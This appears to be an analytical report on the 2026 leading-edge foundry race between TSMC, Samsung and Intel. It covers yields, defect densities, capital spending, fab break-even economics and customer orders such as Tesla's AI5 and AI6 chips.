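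Samsung's SF2 is also less dense than TSMC's N2, so the same design takes up more area. Fewer chips fit on each wafer, and each chip is more likely to have a defect. If a design that takes up 1 square centimeter on N2 were 15 percent larger on SF2, its yield on SF2 would fall from 55 to 50 percent, and each good chip would cost about $76 even with the 30 percent discount.

A foundry can reassure customers by charging only for working chips, but then it bears the loss on defective ones. Scarcity matters more, because a customer that TSMC has turned away must choose between a chip from Samsung or Intel and no chip, and may accept a higher cost if the chips arrive on time. Yield still limits how many working chips that customer can get from a given number of wafers.

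### The reported figures

Intel has announced only one absolute defect density for 18A. In September 2024, more than a year before volume production, Sell (2024) put it below 0.40 defects per square centimeter in *Continued Momentum for Intel 18A*. The highest reported yield for 18A, 85 percent, comes from a research note by the bank KeyBanc. Internet users passed the note to Wccftech, and TechNews' *AMD 也下單？* (2026) then relayed the figure.

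| Process | Figure | Date | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC N2 | "Good", no number | October 2026 | Company statement | 张 |
| TSMC N2 | 65–75% | September 2026 | Press estimate without a source | 陳 |
| Intel 18A | Below 0.40 defects per cm² | September 2024 | Company statement | Sell |
| Intel 18A | 85% | July 2026 | Third-hand report of a bank's note | TechNews |
| Intel 18A | 55–65% | September 2026 | Press estimate without a source | 陳 |
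| Intel 18A | 70% | November 2026 | Chief executive's remark, measure unspecified | Rojas |
| Samsung 2 nm | Near 55% | August 2026 | Press report without a named source | Tom's Hardware |
| Samsung 2 nm | 40–50% | September 2026 | Press estimate without a source | 陳 |

Yield estimates for 18A between July and November 2026 range from 55 to 85 percent. For a 1-square-centimeter chip, those yields correspond to 0.60 and 0.16 defects per square centimeter. At those defect densities, an 8-square-centimeter chip without spare circuitry would yield 0.8 percent and 27 percent, respectively, so the figures don't establish whether 18A is ready for large chips.

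Samsung's 2-nanometer yields were still a concern late in the year. In August, Wang (2026) reported in *Samsung Foundry nears full utilization, but 2nm yields remain a hurdle* that Samsung's foundry business could be running close to full capacity in the second half of the year. High utilization does not show that the newest process works well, since a foundry can fill its fabs with orders for older ones. In September, Wang (2026) reported in *Samsung, Qualcomm deepen 2nm talks as pricing and yield hurdles persist* that price and yield were still unresolved in Samsung's 2-nanometer talks with Qualcomm. Lee (2026) made much the same point on December 2 in *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key*, about reports that Amazon and Google were considering Samsung.

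### Why the percentages don't give a ranking

The same process can have almost any yield, depending on the chip. In December 2024, *Former Intel CEO Gelsinger addresses 18A chip yield controversy* reported calculations by the analyst Ian Cutress that 18A, at 0.4 defects per square centimeter, would yield about 65 percent for a laptop or phone chip and 8 percent for a die of the maximum size. The article also mentioned a yield of 99 percent, which at that defect density would require a chip of only about 2.5 square millimeters in the exponential model.

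A leak in late 2024 put 18A's yield at 10 percent. Pat Gelsinger, who had just left as Intel's chief executive, objected that a yield percentage is meaningless without a die size. HotHardware's *Former Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger Sets The Record Straight* pointed out that the original report had not identified the chip or given its dimensions. If the leak concerned a maximum-size die, 10 percent would have been consistent with Intel's own defect density figure of 0.40.

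Different chip sizes could even mean that Samsung's process has slightly fewer defects per unit area than Intel's, despite its lower reported yield. Suppose Samsung's 55 percent yield was for a chip of 1.4 square centimeters and Intel's 70 percent was for a chip of 0.8 square centimeters. The implied defect densities would be 0.43 per square centimeter for Samsung and 0.45 for Intel.

"Yield" also has several meanings. Functional yield counts chips that pass basic electrical tests. Parametric yield counts those that also meet speed and power requirements, and a company may use a third measure for the share it can sell. 凤凰网's *英特尔CEO确认：Intel 18A良品率已提升至70%* (2026) points out that Tan did not say which he meant, although the industry usually means functional yield. A manufacturer can raise parametric yield by lowering the required speed. Samsung may have done this with the Exynos 2600, as Android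 Authority suggested, and a customer with a demanding design would learn very little about the process from such a change.

Intel's own yield figures are hard to compare. A defect density of 0.40 per square centimeter in 2024 would have given a 1-square-centimeter chip a yield of about 67 percent. Yet when Tan took over in early 2025, both functional and parametric yields were low and unpredictable, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel CEO recognizes its 18A node for external customers*. The 70 percent yield Tan gave in November 2026 would mean a defect density of 0.36 for a chip of the same size, barely better than the 2024 figure. Intel is unlikely to have made so little progress in two years, so the 2024 figure probably covered only random defects and left out other losses, such as slow chips and wafers that failed as a whole.

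Variation between wafers seems to have been part of Intel's trouble. The company acknowledged in early 2026 that 18A still suffered from process variability. Shilov (2026), in *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims*, relayed a report in July that Intel had solved the wafer-to-wafer part of the problem. An outside customer has to plan a launch around the number of chips it will receive, so an average yield of 70 percent is much less useful if one batch yields 85 percent and the next 55.

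Samsung's 55 percent figure is also three months older than Intel's 70 percent figure, and yields can change a lot in that time early in a production ramp.

### How fast yields are improving

TSMC's record on older nodes gives a benchmark for how quickly defects decline. Its 7-nanometer process had about 0.33 defects per square centimeter three quarters before mass production, according to Tom's Hardware. Cutress (2020) reported in *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’* that the figure was down to 0.09 three quarters after volume production began. Defect density therefore fell about 7 percent a month over a year and a half. If it fell at the same rate on Samsung's 2-nanometer process, a 1-square-centimeter chip with a 55 percent yield in August would reach 62 percent by November.

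For N2, TSMC has released only a relative comparison, an April 2025 chart of its defect density against that of earlier nodes at the same stage. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* reported that TSMC concluded N2's defect density was lower than that of the 7-, 5- and 3-nanometer processes two quarters before mass production. The article itself describes the curves less favorably, saying N2 started above the 5-nanometer process and then closely followed the 3-nanometer one. Either result is good for a process that is TSMC's first to use gate-all-around transistors.

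TSMC named production volume and product variety as the main drivers of faster yield improvement. Each wafer is a chance to find a fault, and different designs expose different weaknesses in a process. TSMC said its N2 process had attracted more new tape-outs (finished designs handed over for manufacture) than its predecessors. This advantage tends to sustain itself, because customers' designs help TSMC improve yields, and better yields attract more customers. Intel can also learn from the large volume of its own processors, but they cover a narrower range of designs.

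Intel has said more than its rivals about its rate of improvement. In May 2026, Tan said 18A yields were rising by 7 to 8 percent a month, according to TrendForce's *Intel 18A Yields Up 7%–8% Monthly as 2H26 Customers Expected* (2026). Intel had earlier described 7 percent a month as the industry average for a new ramp, in remarks that Overclock3D's *Intel confirms steady 18A yield improvements and 14A progress* quoted. It did not make clear 7 percent of what. Counting back from 70 percent in November at 7 percent a month gives very different starting points for May:

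| Meaning of "7 percent a month" | Implied yield in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Yield rises by 7 percentage points | 28% |
| Yield rises by 7 percent of its previous level | 47% |
| Defects fall by 7 percent, on a 1 cm² chip | 58% |

The last reading would match TSMC's pace at 7 nanometers, although Intel has not said it measures improvement this way. None of the three readings fits a yield of 85 percent in July followed by 70 percent in November. Either KeyBanc's figure was wrong or it measured something else.

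TechNews' *英特爾承認太快推 Intel 18A 超出能力範圍，但 Intel 14A 因此得益進度順利* (2026) reported that Intel's chief financial officer, David Zinsner, conceded in June that 18A's delays came partly from attempting too big a step. Intel then focused on stabilizing performance before improving yield month by month. In August, Zinsner said that defects on its next process, 14A, were falling faster than planned and faster than on any Intel node since 22 nanometers. Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected* cautions that this describes the speed of improvement without giving the defect level. Inspection tools have also changed since 2010, so Intel may not count the same flaws as defects today.

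No comparable series exists for Samsung. The estimates of 55 percent in August and 40 to 50 percent in September come from different publications, so they are not evidence of a decline. Samsung's record with its previous generation gives some reason to doubt a quick recovery. 陳 blames successive yield setbacks at 3 and 2 nanometers for Samsung's weakening hold on orders for flagship chips.

Public evidence on Samsung's 3-nanometer yields is mostly indirect. Samsung began production in 2022 but did not release a 3-nanometer phone processor until 2025. Its earlier 3-nanometer products, for bitcoin mining and wearable devices, were small chips, which a foundry can make profitably at a defect density too high for larger ones. This history is consistent with severe yield problems, though weak demand from outside customers would also explain part of the delay.

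### Better evidence

Companies could improve the reported figures most directly by publishing defect densities, provided they also named the product or test chip and said what they counted as a defect. TSMC has done something close to this. Cutress reported a density of 0.10 to 0.11 defects per square centimeter for its 5-nanometer process in August 2020, when it was already in high-volume production. At 0.10, the exponential model gives a yield of 90 percent for a 1-square-centimeter chip and 45 percent for one of 8 square centimeters. Samsung or Intel could do a great deal to persuade designers of large chips by publishing a similar number. Yields on small test memories, such as the one TSMC announced for A14, can't replace a published defect density.

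Profit margins are harder to interpret but also harder to present selectively. In October 2025, Zinsner said 18A yields were "adequate to address supply" but too low for the margins Intel needed, according to SemiWiki. He expected yields to reach the right level for costs by the end of 2026 and an industry-acceptable level in 2027. Two months later, Intel's head of investor relations gave a slightly earlier goal of industry-standard yields by the end of 2026 or early 2027 (Bashir, 2025). Tan's 70 percent is compatible with either timetable because Intel has not defined the standard.

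TSMC's margin supports its claim that N2 yields well. Its gross margin fell by 1.3 percentage points in the third quarter of 2026, mainly because of the N2 ramp, while N2's share of wafer revenue rose by five points. If N2 caused the whole fall and margins on other nodes held steady, N2's gross margin would be roughly 40 percent. The estimate is crude, and high prices also raise the margin, but it would be difficult to earn that much on a new process with very poor yields. Tom's Hardware reports that a 55 percent yield is too low for Samsung to make a profit on advanced nodes. Outsiders can't check this, because Samsung doesn't publish a separate profit figure for its foundry.

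Output alone is weaker evidence of good yields than margins are, because a company with enough wafers can meet a shipping target despite poor yields by discarding more chips. Intel (2026) reported in its second-quarter remarks that its factories had exceeded their internal volume targets through better yields, shorter production times and more wafer starts.

On-time delivery to outside customers is a better test, because a customer will notice if its chips are late or too few. Apple's N2 phone processor reached stores in September 2026, less than a year after TSMC began volume production. Intel had planned a faster ramp for Panther Lake, and Tesla's AI6 chip has reportedly slipped by around six months after a delayed engineering run on Samsung's 2-nanometer line. The designer can also be at fault for a late chip, so one delay proves little. Repeated deliveries of a large die would be more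 convincing than deliveries of phone chips, because a process with 0.36 defects per square centimeter can produce plenty of working small chips but very few working large ones.

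## Spending, profits and factory capacity

TSMC plans to spend about three times as much as Intel on factories and equipment in 2026, and it can pay for all of this from its own operations. Samsung and Intel support their foundries with money from their other businesses, and Intel has also raised money by selling shares. A shortage of TSMC wafers gives both companies a chance to win orders, but TSMC is building factories so fast that this chance may not last.

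### Capital spending in 2025 and 2026

Capital spending, the money a company puts into buildings and machines, is an early sign of which companies will be able to make chips a few years later.

| Company | 2025 | 2026 | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | $40.9 billion | $60–64 billion budget | Whole company |
| Intel | About $18 billion planned | $20 billion forecast | Whole company |
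| Samsung | About $3.5 billion, press estimate | Not disclosed | Foundry only |

TSMC began 2026 with a budget of $52 billion to $56 billion and raised it in July. It said on its second-quarter call that 70 to 80 percent of the new budget would go to advanced processes, which works out to $42 billion to $51 billion. That is more than twice Intel's entire budget. Some of this money may go to nodes behind the leading edge, because TSMC counts everything from 7 nanometers down as "advanced" when it reports revenue, but the new logic fabs it has described in most detail are for 3 nanometers and below.

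TSMC may not spend its full 2026 budget, which it left unchanged in October. It had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September, according to 张 in *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*, which leaves at least $19 billion for the fourth quarter. The most it has spent in a quarter so far this year is $15.7 billion. If it only matched that, its 2026 total would be about $56 billion, still more than a third above 2025.

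In July Intel raised its forecast for 2026 capital spending from $18 billion to $20 billion, Rooprai reported in *Intel raises $20 billion from upsized share sale*. To reach that, it will have to spend much more in the second half of the year than in the first, when it spent $7.6 billion on property and equipment, down from $10.7 billion in the first half of 2025 (Intel, 2026). Not all the money is for the 18A and 14A processes. In July Intel also announced a €5 billion expansion in Ireland, equal to more than a quarter of its 2026 budget, to make server processors on the older Intel 3 process.

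Samsung is the hardest to compare because it does not say how much of its chip investment goes to the foundry. In October 2025 it expected to invest 40.9 trillion won, about $29 billion, in its chip division that year, but most of the division's business is memory. Korean press reports early in 2025 put the foundry's budget at around 5 trillion won, half the 2024 level. That estimate came before Samsung's large contract with Tesla, so actual spending may have been higher. Even if the foundry spent twice the estimate, TSMC would have outspent it by more than five to one.

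The spending gap with Intel is likely to widen in 2027. Goldman Sachs expects TSMC to spend $85 billion and UBS expects $90 billion, while the average forecast in a Bloomberg survey is $75 billion. TSMC has given no figure for 2027, but says its total spending for 2026 to 2028 will be significantly higher than for the previous three years.

TSMC's spending isn't unusually high relative to its revenue. If it meets its fourth-quarter forecast, its 2026 revenue will be about $176 billion, and its capital budget will be about 35 percent of that. Intel's capital budget is about 31 percent of its revenue, which ran at about $65 billion a year in the second and third quarters. Because Intel's revenue is so much smaller, it would have to invest most of it to match TSMC's spending on advanced processes alone.

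### Revenue and margins

TSMC's revenue reached $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 41 percent from a year earlier, as Nordqvist reported in *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (2026). Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after manufacturing costs, was 66.4 percent, up from the 59.5 percent TSMC (2025) had reported a year earlier. The margin rose even though N2 was new and TSMC's overseas fabs cost more to run than those in Taiwan.

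N2 made up 8 percent of wafer revenue and 3-nanometer processes made up 33 percent, so the two leading-edge generations together earned up to $19 billion. N2 revenue grew from about $1.2 billion to about $3.7 billion in three months. These estimates are slightly high because they apply the percentages to total revenue, which includes packaging and some other services that wafer revenue leaves out.

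Intel Foundry is growing too, and its losses are shrinking:

| Quarter | Revenue | Operating loss | Loss as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | $4.4 billion | $3.2 billion | 72% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $5.4 billion | $2.4 billion | 44% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $5.8 billion | $2.1 billion | 36% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | $1.9 billion | 28% |

*Intel Posts Results, Losses Mount For Foundry Unit* (Lapedus, 2026) is the source for the first-quarter figures, and *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (Hsiao, 2026) is the source for the latest loss. The 40% cut in 18A costs helps explain the improvement. Higher output must also have helped, because it spreads the cost of the fabs over more wafers.

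Most of this revenue comes from Intel's own product divisions, which buy wafers from the foundry. Intel removes these internal sales from its consolidated accounts. *Intel's Q3'26 financial results* (Blackwood, 2026) reports eliminations of $6.3 billion in the third quarter, against foundry revenue of $6.7 billion. The difference suggests that outside customers paid roughly $0.4 billion, up from about $0.3 billion in the second quarter. This is only an estimate, because other parts of Intel also make internal sales. It also includes packaging and older processes. Some of it may come from Altera, a maker of programmable chips whose wafer purchases have counted as external rather than internal sales since Intel stopped consolidating it in September 2025.

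By this estimate, TSMC's revenue from outside customers is roughly a hundred times Intel's. The foundry's loss is a less reliable measure because it depends on the prices Intel sets for internal sales. If Intel's product divisions paid the foundry more per wafer, the foundry would lose less, but the divisions would earn less and Intel's total profit would stay the same.

Samsung reports a single operating profit for its foundry, memory and chip-design businesses, so a good quarter for memory can hide a large foundry loss. It does publish memory revenue separately. In the third quarter of 2025, memory accounted for 26.7 trillion won of the division's 33.1 trillion won in sales, leaving roughly 6.4 trillion won (about $4.6 billion) for the foundry and chip-design businesses combined.

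For the same quarter, TrendForce put TSMC's share of worldwide foundry revenue at 71 percent and Samsung's at 6.8 percent. These shares cover all nodes, including decades-old processes for cheap chips, so they don't measure who supplies the leading edge. They also leave out most of Intel's output, which Intel makes for itself. They probably understate TSMC's lead at the newest nodes. Samsung's share implies about $3.2 billion in revenue across all its nodes, while TSMC was earning around $7 billion from 3-nanometer wafers alone.

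### What an empty fab costs

A fab costs nearly as much when idle as when full, because accountants spread its purchase price over several years. This expense, called depreciation, is the same however many wafers the fab makes.

If a company writes off a hypothetical $25 billion fab over five years, depreciation is $5 billion a year. That is about $8,300 per wafer if the fab makes 600,000 wafers a year, and about $16,700 if it makes half as many.

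Two more assumptions in the table are that the fab's owner sells wafers for $21,000, the price used earlier for Samsung's 2-nanometer process with a 30 percent discount, and spends $7,000 per wafer on materials, electricity, labor and everything else that varies with output.

| Share of capacity used | Wafers a year | Depreciation per wafer | Annual profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 600,000 | $8,300 | $3.4 billion profit |
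| 75% | 450,000 | $11,100 | $1.3 billion profit |
| 50% | 300,000 | $16,700 | $0.8 billion loss |
| 25% | 150,000 | $33,300 | $2.9 billion loss |

The fab breaks even at about 60 percent of capacity. If it could charge $30,000 a wafer, the reported price of N2, it would break even at about 36 percent and earn $1.9 billion a year at half capacity. Real costs differ between companies, and a new process needs several years of research before a fab can use it, but the comparison explains much of how the three makers invest. At TSMC's price, extra capacity is worth adding if the company expects to sell a little more than a third of it, while a challenger that charges less has to be confident of selling well over half. Tan's policy of adding foundry capacity only for committed customers therefore makes sense for Intel, but it also means Intel will rarely have spare capacity when a customer needs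 wafers quickly.

Fabs become much cheaper to run once their owner has written off the equipment. TSMC is converting 5-nanometer machines in Taiwan to 3-nanometer production. It began making 5-nanometer chips in 2020, so some of those machines have probably completed a five-year write-off. A company buying its first large set of machines for a node doesn't get this saving.

### How Samsung and Intel pay for their losses

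Samsung can draw on its profits from memory chips, which the AI boom has made enormous. In July TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts that his South Korean competitor was making "a huge amount of money" and that he was jealous. He later mentioned a memory company's gross margin of 86 percent, well above TSMC's.

These profits make it unlikely that Samsung will have to close its foundry for lack of cash. Samsung may still not expand it, because a new memory line is currently expected to earn a much better return than a 2-nanometer line with uncertain yields. Memory is also cyclical, and if memory prices fall, the foundry's budget could shrink while its own customers are cutting orders.

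Intel subsidizes its foundry with profits from processors. Its product divisions made an operating profit of $4.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice the foundry's loss. In the third quarter, revenue from data-center and AI products rose 78 percent to $7.3 billion, because AI agents need many ordinary processors as well as accelerators. TSMC makes some of Intel's PC chips, so the profits that keep Intel's fabs running depend partly on a competitor.

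To reach $20 billion in capital spending in 2026, Intel would have to invest about $6.2 billion a quarter in the second half, more than the $5.1 billion in cash its operations generated in the third quarter. TSMC's operations generated about $29 billion in the same quarter, roughly twice its capital spending, and it held $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September.

Outside investors have filled Intel's funding gap. In 2025 Nvidia agreed to buy $5 billion of its shares and SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, put in $2 billion, according to Particle News' *Intel returns to profit as cost cuts and new backers lift Q3*. The U.S. government also became a shareholder. These investments keep the foundry running but don't commit the investors to buying its wafers.

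Intel also has partners that pay part of the cost of particular fabs in return for a share of the proceeds. In the first half of 2026, Intel received $4.1 billion from them and paid them $14.3 billion. Because of those payments, its cash and short-term investments fell from $37.4 billion to $29.7 billion in those six months, even though it borrowed $4 billion more than it repaid.

The largest sum came from a share sale in August 2026. Intel sold 210.5 million new shares at $95 each and gave the banks an option to buy 31.6 million more, which would bring the total to $23 billion (Intel, 2026). Blackwood gives $23 billion as the final amount, so the banks evidently used the whole option. The sale increased the number of shares by about 5 percent and raised slightly more than one year of Intel's capital spending. Intel said only that the money was for general corporate purposes, possibly including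 capital expenditure. Part of it may go to advanced packaging rather than logic. In March, Zinsner said that packaging deals worth billions of dollars a year were close (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

Intel could raise so much because its share price had nearly tripled since January. On October 30, after the third-quarter results, the shares fell by as much as 30 percent (Europa Press, *Intel se desploma hasta un 30% tras perder 11.441 millones de dólares*, 2026). 권 (2026), in *인텔, 3분기 매출 증가에도 주가 급락...PC 침체 4분기 전망이 발목*, attributed the weak fourth-quarter forecast to an accident at an Intel plant in Israel and to falling PC demand, caused by scarce and expensive memory. The memory shortage that increases Samsung's profits is therefore hurting Intel. At a price 30 percent below $95, Intel would have to issue over 40 percent more shares to raise the same amount.

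Intel's net loss of $11.4 billion over nine months overstates its difficulties. Intel has promised shares to the U.S. government under a contract, and accounting rules required it to record a loss as those shares became more valuable. This reduced its second-quarter result by $12.5 billion but used no cash. The foundry's operating losses, about $6.4 billion over the same nine months, are a better measure of what that business costs Intel.

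### The decision on 14A

The most important recent question about Intel's future at the leading edge was whether it would develop another node. In a July 2025 filing, Intel warned that it might pause or abandon 14A and all later nodes if it failed to win a significant outside customer. Tan told employees that month that there would be "no more blank checks". Intel expected to make most of its own products on 18A and its variants until at least 2030, so stopping wouldn't have closed its fabs immediately. But Intel would have fallen further behind with every TSMC generation, and if Samsung had also dropped out, TSMC would probably have become the sole producer at the leading edge.

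The warning followed from Intel's fixed costs. In the example above, the fab breaks even at 60 percent of capacity, so if Intel's own processors filled only 40 percent, outside customers would have to fill another 20 percent. Developing a node adds billions of dollars in costs before Intel sells the first wafer, which raises the volume it needs to break even.

In July 2026 Intel reversed its position and committed to high-volume production on 14A in 2028. Rooprai reports that Intel had Tesla as a 14A customer by then. Intel's own needs had changed at least as much. Its data-center revenue had risen to $6.3 billion a quarter, from $3.9 billion a year earlier, when it was cutting jobs, and demand for its processors exceeded what its fabs could make. If Intel's own chips can fill most of a 14A fab, it no longer needs the first outside customer's orders to justify the whole node. A higher share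 price also gave Intel a way to pay for the equipment before any 14A revenue arrived.

The commitment makes an early exit by Intel much less likely, but Intel could still change the plan, as it did when it canceled 20A close to production. In the legal notices for its August share sale, Intel still listed the search for large outside 14A customers as a risk. In October it released version 0.9 of the 14A design kit, which is close enough to final for customers to begin serious work, but according to Blackwood, Intel named no new customer for high-volume production in its results.

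Intel's capital spending over the next year will be the best evidence of whether it intends to make 14A chips for many customers as well as for itself. A fab that is to run at high volume in 2028 needs most of its machines by then, so spending should rise well above $20 billion in 2027 if Intel has that intention. A flat budget would suggest a smaller ramp, with Intel mainly making its own processors and doing little foundry work for other companies.

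### TSMC's shortage

In July 2026, when lead times at TSMC were already above a year, Wei told analysts that "the gap is so big" between demand and supply. The shortage is especially severe at 3 nanometers, where the new AI accelerators compete with phone and PC processors for wafers.

Ordinarily TSMC stops adding capacity to a node once it has reached its target and puts its money into the next one. It has broken with this practice for N3. In October, according to the call transcript published by 张, it gave these dates for new 3-nanometer production:

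| Fab | Start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan: fab already planned | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona: second fab | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, Taiwan: additional fab | First half of 2028 |
| Japan: second fab | 2028 |

TSMC is more than doubling its N2 capacity in 2027, shifting work between its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometer lines, and trying to get more wafers out of existing fabs. It is building or equipping about 20 fabs at once, including packaging plants, compared with its usual four or five. It plans 13 in Taiwan over the next several years and another five or six abroad.

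TSMC was slow to build partly because it distrusts its customers' forecasts. Wei said he believed every customer was telling the truth about its needs, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". Several companies may be planning to win the same business, and each asks for enough wafers to supply it. TSMC therefore sends staff to check on data-center construction and power supplies before it commits money. This protects it from empty fabs but leaves some demand unmet when forecasts turn out to be right.

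The $25 billion fab example suggests that TSMC could be less cautious about adding capacity. At $30,000 a wafer, it loses $23,000 before depreciation on each wafer it could have sold but didn't make, compared with about $8,300 on each unit of capacity it leaves unused. In July, a JPMorgan analyst suggested that a long period of undersupply was undesirable for a market leader. Wei replied that TSMC considers the competition whenever it plans capacity. In October he said more bluntly that TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others.

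### Will the overflow last?

Some of the demand TSMC can't meet goes to Samsung and Intel. One view is that this overflow will sustain them. It brings in revenue, fills fabs that would otherwise lose money, and gives engineers more wafers and more varied designs to learn from. It also gives customers a reason to do the expensive work of adapting a design to a second foundry, which they would have little reason to do if TSMC could supply everything they wanted. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030, though he allows for a dip before then.

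The opposing view is that TSMC's new fabs will take the business back. Overflow is the difference between two large and fast-growing quantities, so it can disappear quickly. Suppose customers want 100 units of capacity in 2026, TSMC can supply 80, and TSMC then grows by 50 percent a year. These are illustrative numbers. The overflow depends heavily on how fast demand grows:

| Annual growth in demand | Overflow in 2026 | Overflow in 2027 | Overflow in 2028 |
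|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 | 10 | None; TSMC has 11 to spare |
| 40% | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| 45% | 20 | 25 | 30 |

Timing favors TSMC, because a customer that starts adapting a large chip for Samsung or Intel in late 2026 is unlikely to have it in volume before 2028. By then, TSMC will have opened all four of the 3-nanometer fabs and expanded N2. Orders that Samsung and Intel win during the shortage could therefore reach production just as it ends. Large orders that commit the customer to pay for capacity would protect Samsung and Intel, but loose agreements would let the customer return to TSMC.

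The boom has also left Intel short of capacity. Tan calls increasing the supply of server processors an immediate priority, and an outside customer for 18A competes with those processors for wafers. Weak PC sales may free some capacity, but would also reduce the profits that pay for new fabs. Samsung has more room to take overflow orders at 2 nanometers, provided its yields improve. Orders for its older nodes bring in money but teach it little about the newest one.

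The shortage will probably keep Samsung and Intel in business through 2028, but it won't by itself make either a lasting alternative to TSMC. The greatest danger to them is a slump in AI spending after TSMC's new fabs have opened. TSMC earns enough on each wafer to cut prices and still make a profit with its fabs half empty. Samsung and Intel would be selling below TSMC's falling prices, while the memory and server processor businesses that fund their foundries would probably be slumping too.

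## Customer orders: who has committed to Samsung and Intel

By early December 2026, Samsung had one very large leading-edge contract with a named outside customer, Tesla, and Intel had one with a customer it would not identify. Press reports link about a dozen other companies to the two foundries, but most of those companies are still evaluating a process or negotiating. There is no public evidence that either foundry makes 2-nanometer-class chips in large volume for an outside customer.

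### How firm an order is

Customers usually commit to a foundry in steps, and each step makes it more expensive to leave.

| Stage | What the customer does | What it loses by leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Studies the design kit and tries out sample circuits on a computer | Some engineering time |
| Test chip | Pays for a small chip containing key circuits and measures it | Several months and the cost of the run |
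| Signed contract | Agrees on prices, capacity and sometimes minimum payments | Whatever the contract obliges it to pay |
| Tape-out | Hands over the finished design and pays for the masks | Most of the design work done for that foundry |
| Volume production | Sells products that contain the chip | Its supply, until another version is ready |
| Repeat order | Chooses the same foundry again for the next node | Experience built up over two generations |

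Companies don't always follow this order. Tesla, for example, signed a contract for its AI6 chip while still designing the chip. How firmly a contract commits a customer also depends on its terms, which foundries seldom publish. A contract that makes the customer pay for a minimum number of wafers can be a stronger commitment than a tape-out, while a loose agreement about future capacity is hardly a commitment at all.

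A repeat order is the best evidence, because by then the customer knows how many working chips it received and whether they came on time. Samsung has lost important customers at the reordering stage, including Nvidia and Qualcomm.

### The cost of moving a design

A chip designer that switches foundries can keep the code that defines what its circuits do, but it has to redo the physical layout, because each foundry has its own rules for the width and spacing of wires and its own library of standard cells. Engineers have to place and connect the circuits again and check that every signal still arrives on time. A move to Intel's 18A family also means redesigning the power wiring, because the current comes from the back of the wafer.

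Licensed circuit blocks are another obstacle to moving to Samsung or Intel. Many companies buy ready-made blocks for their chips, such as the circuits that exchange data with memory. These often contain analog circuits, which are very sensitive to the electrical behavior of the transistors. The supplier therefore has to rework the block for each manufacturing process and test it on real silicon. Suppliers have the most reason to do this for the foundry with the most customers, so a company that moves may have to wait for a missing block or pay for its development.

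After tape-out, the chip has to be requalified. The foundry makes the masks, produces engineering samples and qualifies them with the customer before mass production starts (Nam, 2026, *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip*). The customer also needs engineers to maintain two versions of the chip, which takes them away from work on the next product.

Adapting a chip to Samsung's process pays off at much lower volumes when TSMC has no wafers to offer. Suppose, for illustration, that adapting a phone-sized chip to Samsung's 2-nanometer process costs $200 million. Under the earlier assumptions about price and yield, a working chip costs $67 from TSMC and $60 from Samsung at a 30 percent discount. Saving $7 per chip, the customer would have to buy about 29 million chips, or some 81,000 Samsung wafers, to recover the $200 million. But if TSMC has no wafers to offer and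 the customer makes a profit of $500 on every extra chip, it needs only 400,000 chips, or about 1,100 wafers.

Lower prices alone are therefore a weak reason to move orders from TSMC, and a shortage is a strong one. A customer may also want a second supplier to bargain with, a factory outside Taiwan, or a way to avoid American tariffs.

### Tesla's AI5 and AI6

Tesla has committed more to Samsung than any other 2-nanometer customer. Samsung was already making AI4, the chip that runs the driving software in Tesla's cars, when the two companies signed a new contract in July 2025. Outlook Business reports that Samsung disclosed a value of about $16.5 billion and a term running to the end of 2033, but at first withheld the customer's name. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, then identified Tesla as the customer. Fortune's *Samsung’s chip business scores a major Tesla deal* (2025) reports that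 a new plant in Taylor, Texas, will make the AI6 under the contract. SiliconANGLE's *Tesla signs $16.5B chip manufacturing contract with Samsung* (2025) reported that Musk called the $16.5 billion the "bare minimum" and expected actual output to be several times higher.

If all of the $16.5 billion paid for wafers at $21,000 to $24,000 each, the range used earlier for Samsung's 2-nanometer process, it would buy roughly 690,000 to 790,000 wafers, or 9,000 to 10,000 a month from mid-2027 to the end of 2033. That would be a substantial outside order, but it would fill only about a fifth of the hypothetical $25 billion fab described earlier, which had to be 60 percent full to break even. Samsung would need either the much larger volumes Musk mentioned or several more customers to make such a fab profitable.

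In a July 2025 post quoted by ArenaEV, Musk wrote that TSMC would make AI5, the chip before AI6, initially in Taiwan and later in Arizona. By April 2026 Tesla had added Samsung as a second manufacturer. According to Nam, Musk explained that the two versions would differ slightly because the foundries "translate designs to physical form differently". Samsung then spent several more months adapting the design to its process.

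In July a Samsung engineer wrote on LinkedIn that Samsung's version of Tesla's AI5 chip had taped out and that the Taylor plant would make it on the company's latest 2-nanometer process. He deleted the post after the press reported it. TSMC's version had taped out several months earlier (Shilov, 2026, *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry*). Later in July, Musk told investors that he expected mass production in mid-2027 (황, 2026, *테슬라, AI5 칩 내년 중반 양산⋯삼성 파운드리 반등 기대감*). Adding Samsung will therefore have taken between one and two years, even though Tesla already had a design and a working relationship with the foundry.

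TSMC's version of AI5 uses its 3-nanometer process. *Tesla's AI5 Chip Goes to TSMC Affiliate GUC* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a Taiwanese report that Global Unichip (GUC), a design company affiliated with TSMC, had taken on the project. GUC has a limited supply of 3-nanometer wafers and is likely to give large cloud companies priority, which could delay AI5's large-scale use in cars until 2028. Samsung might then make more of the early AI5 chips than TSMC, mainly because TSMC would have too few wafers.

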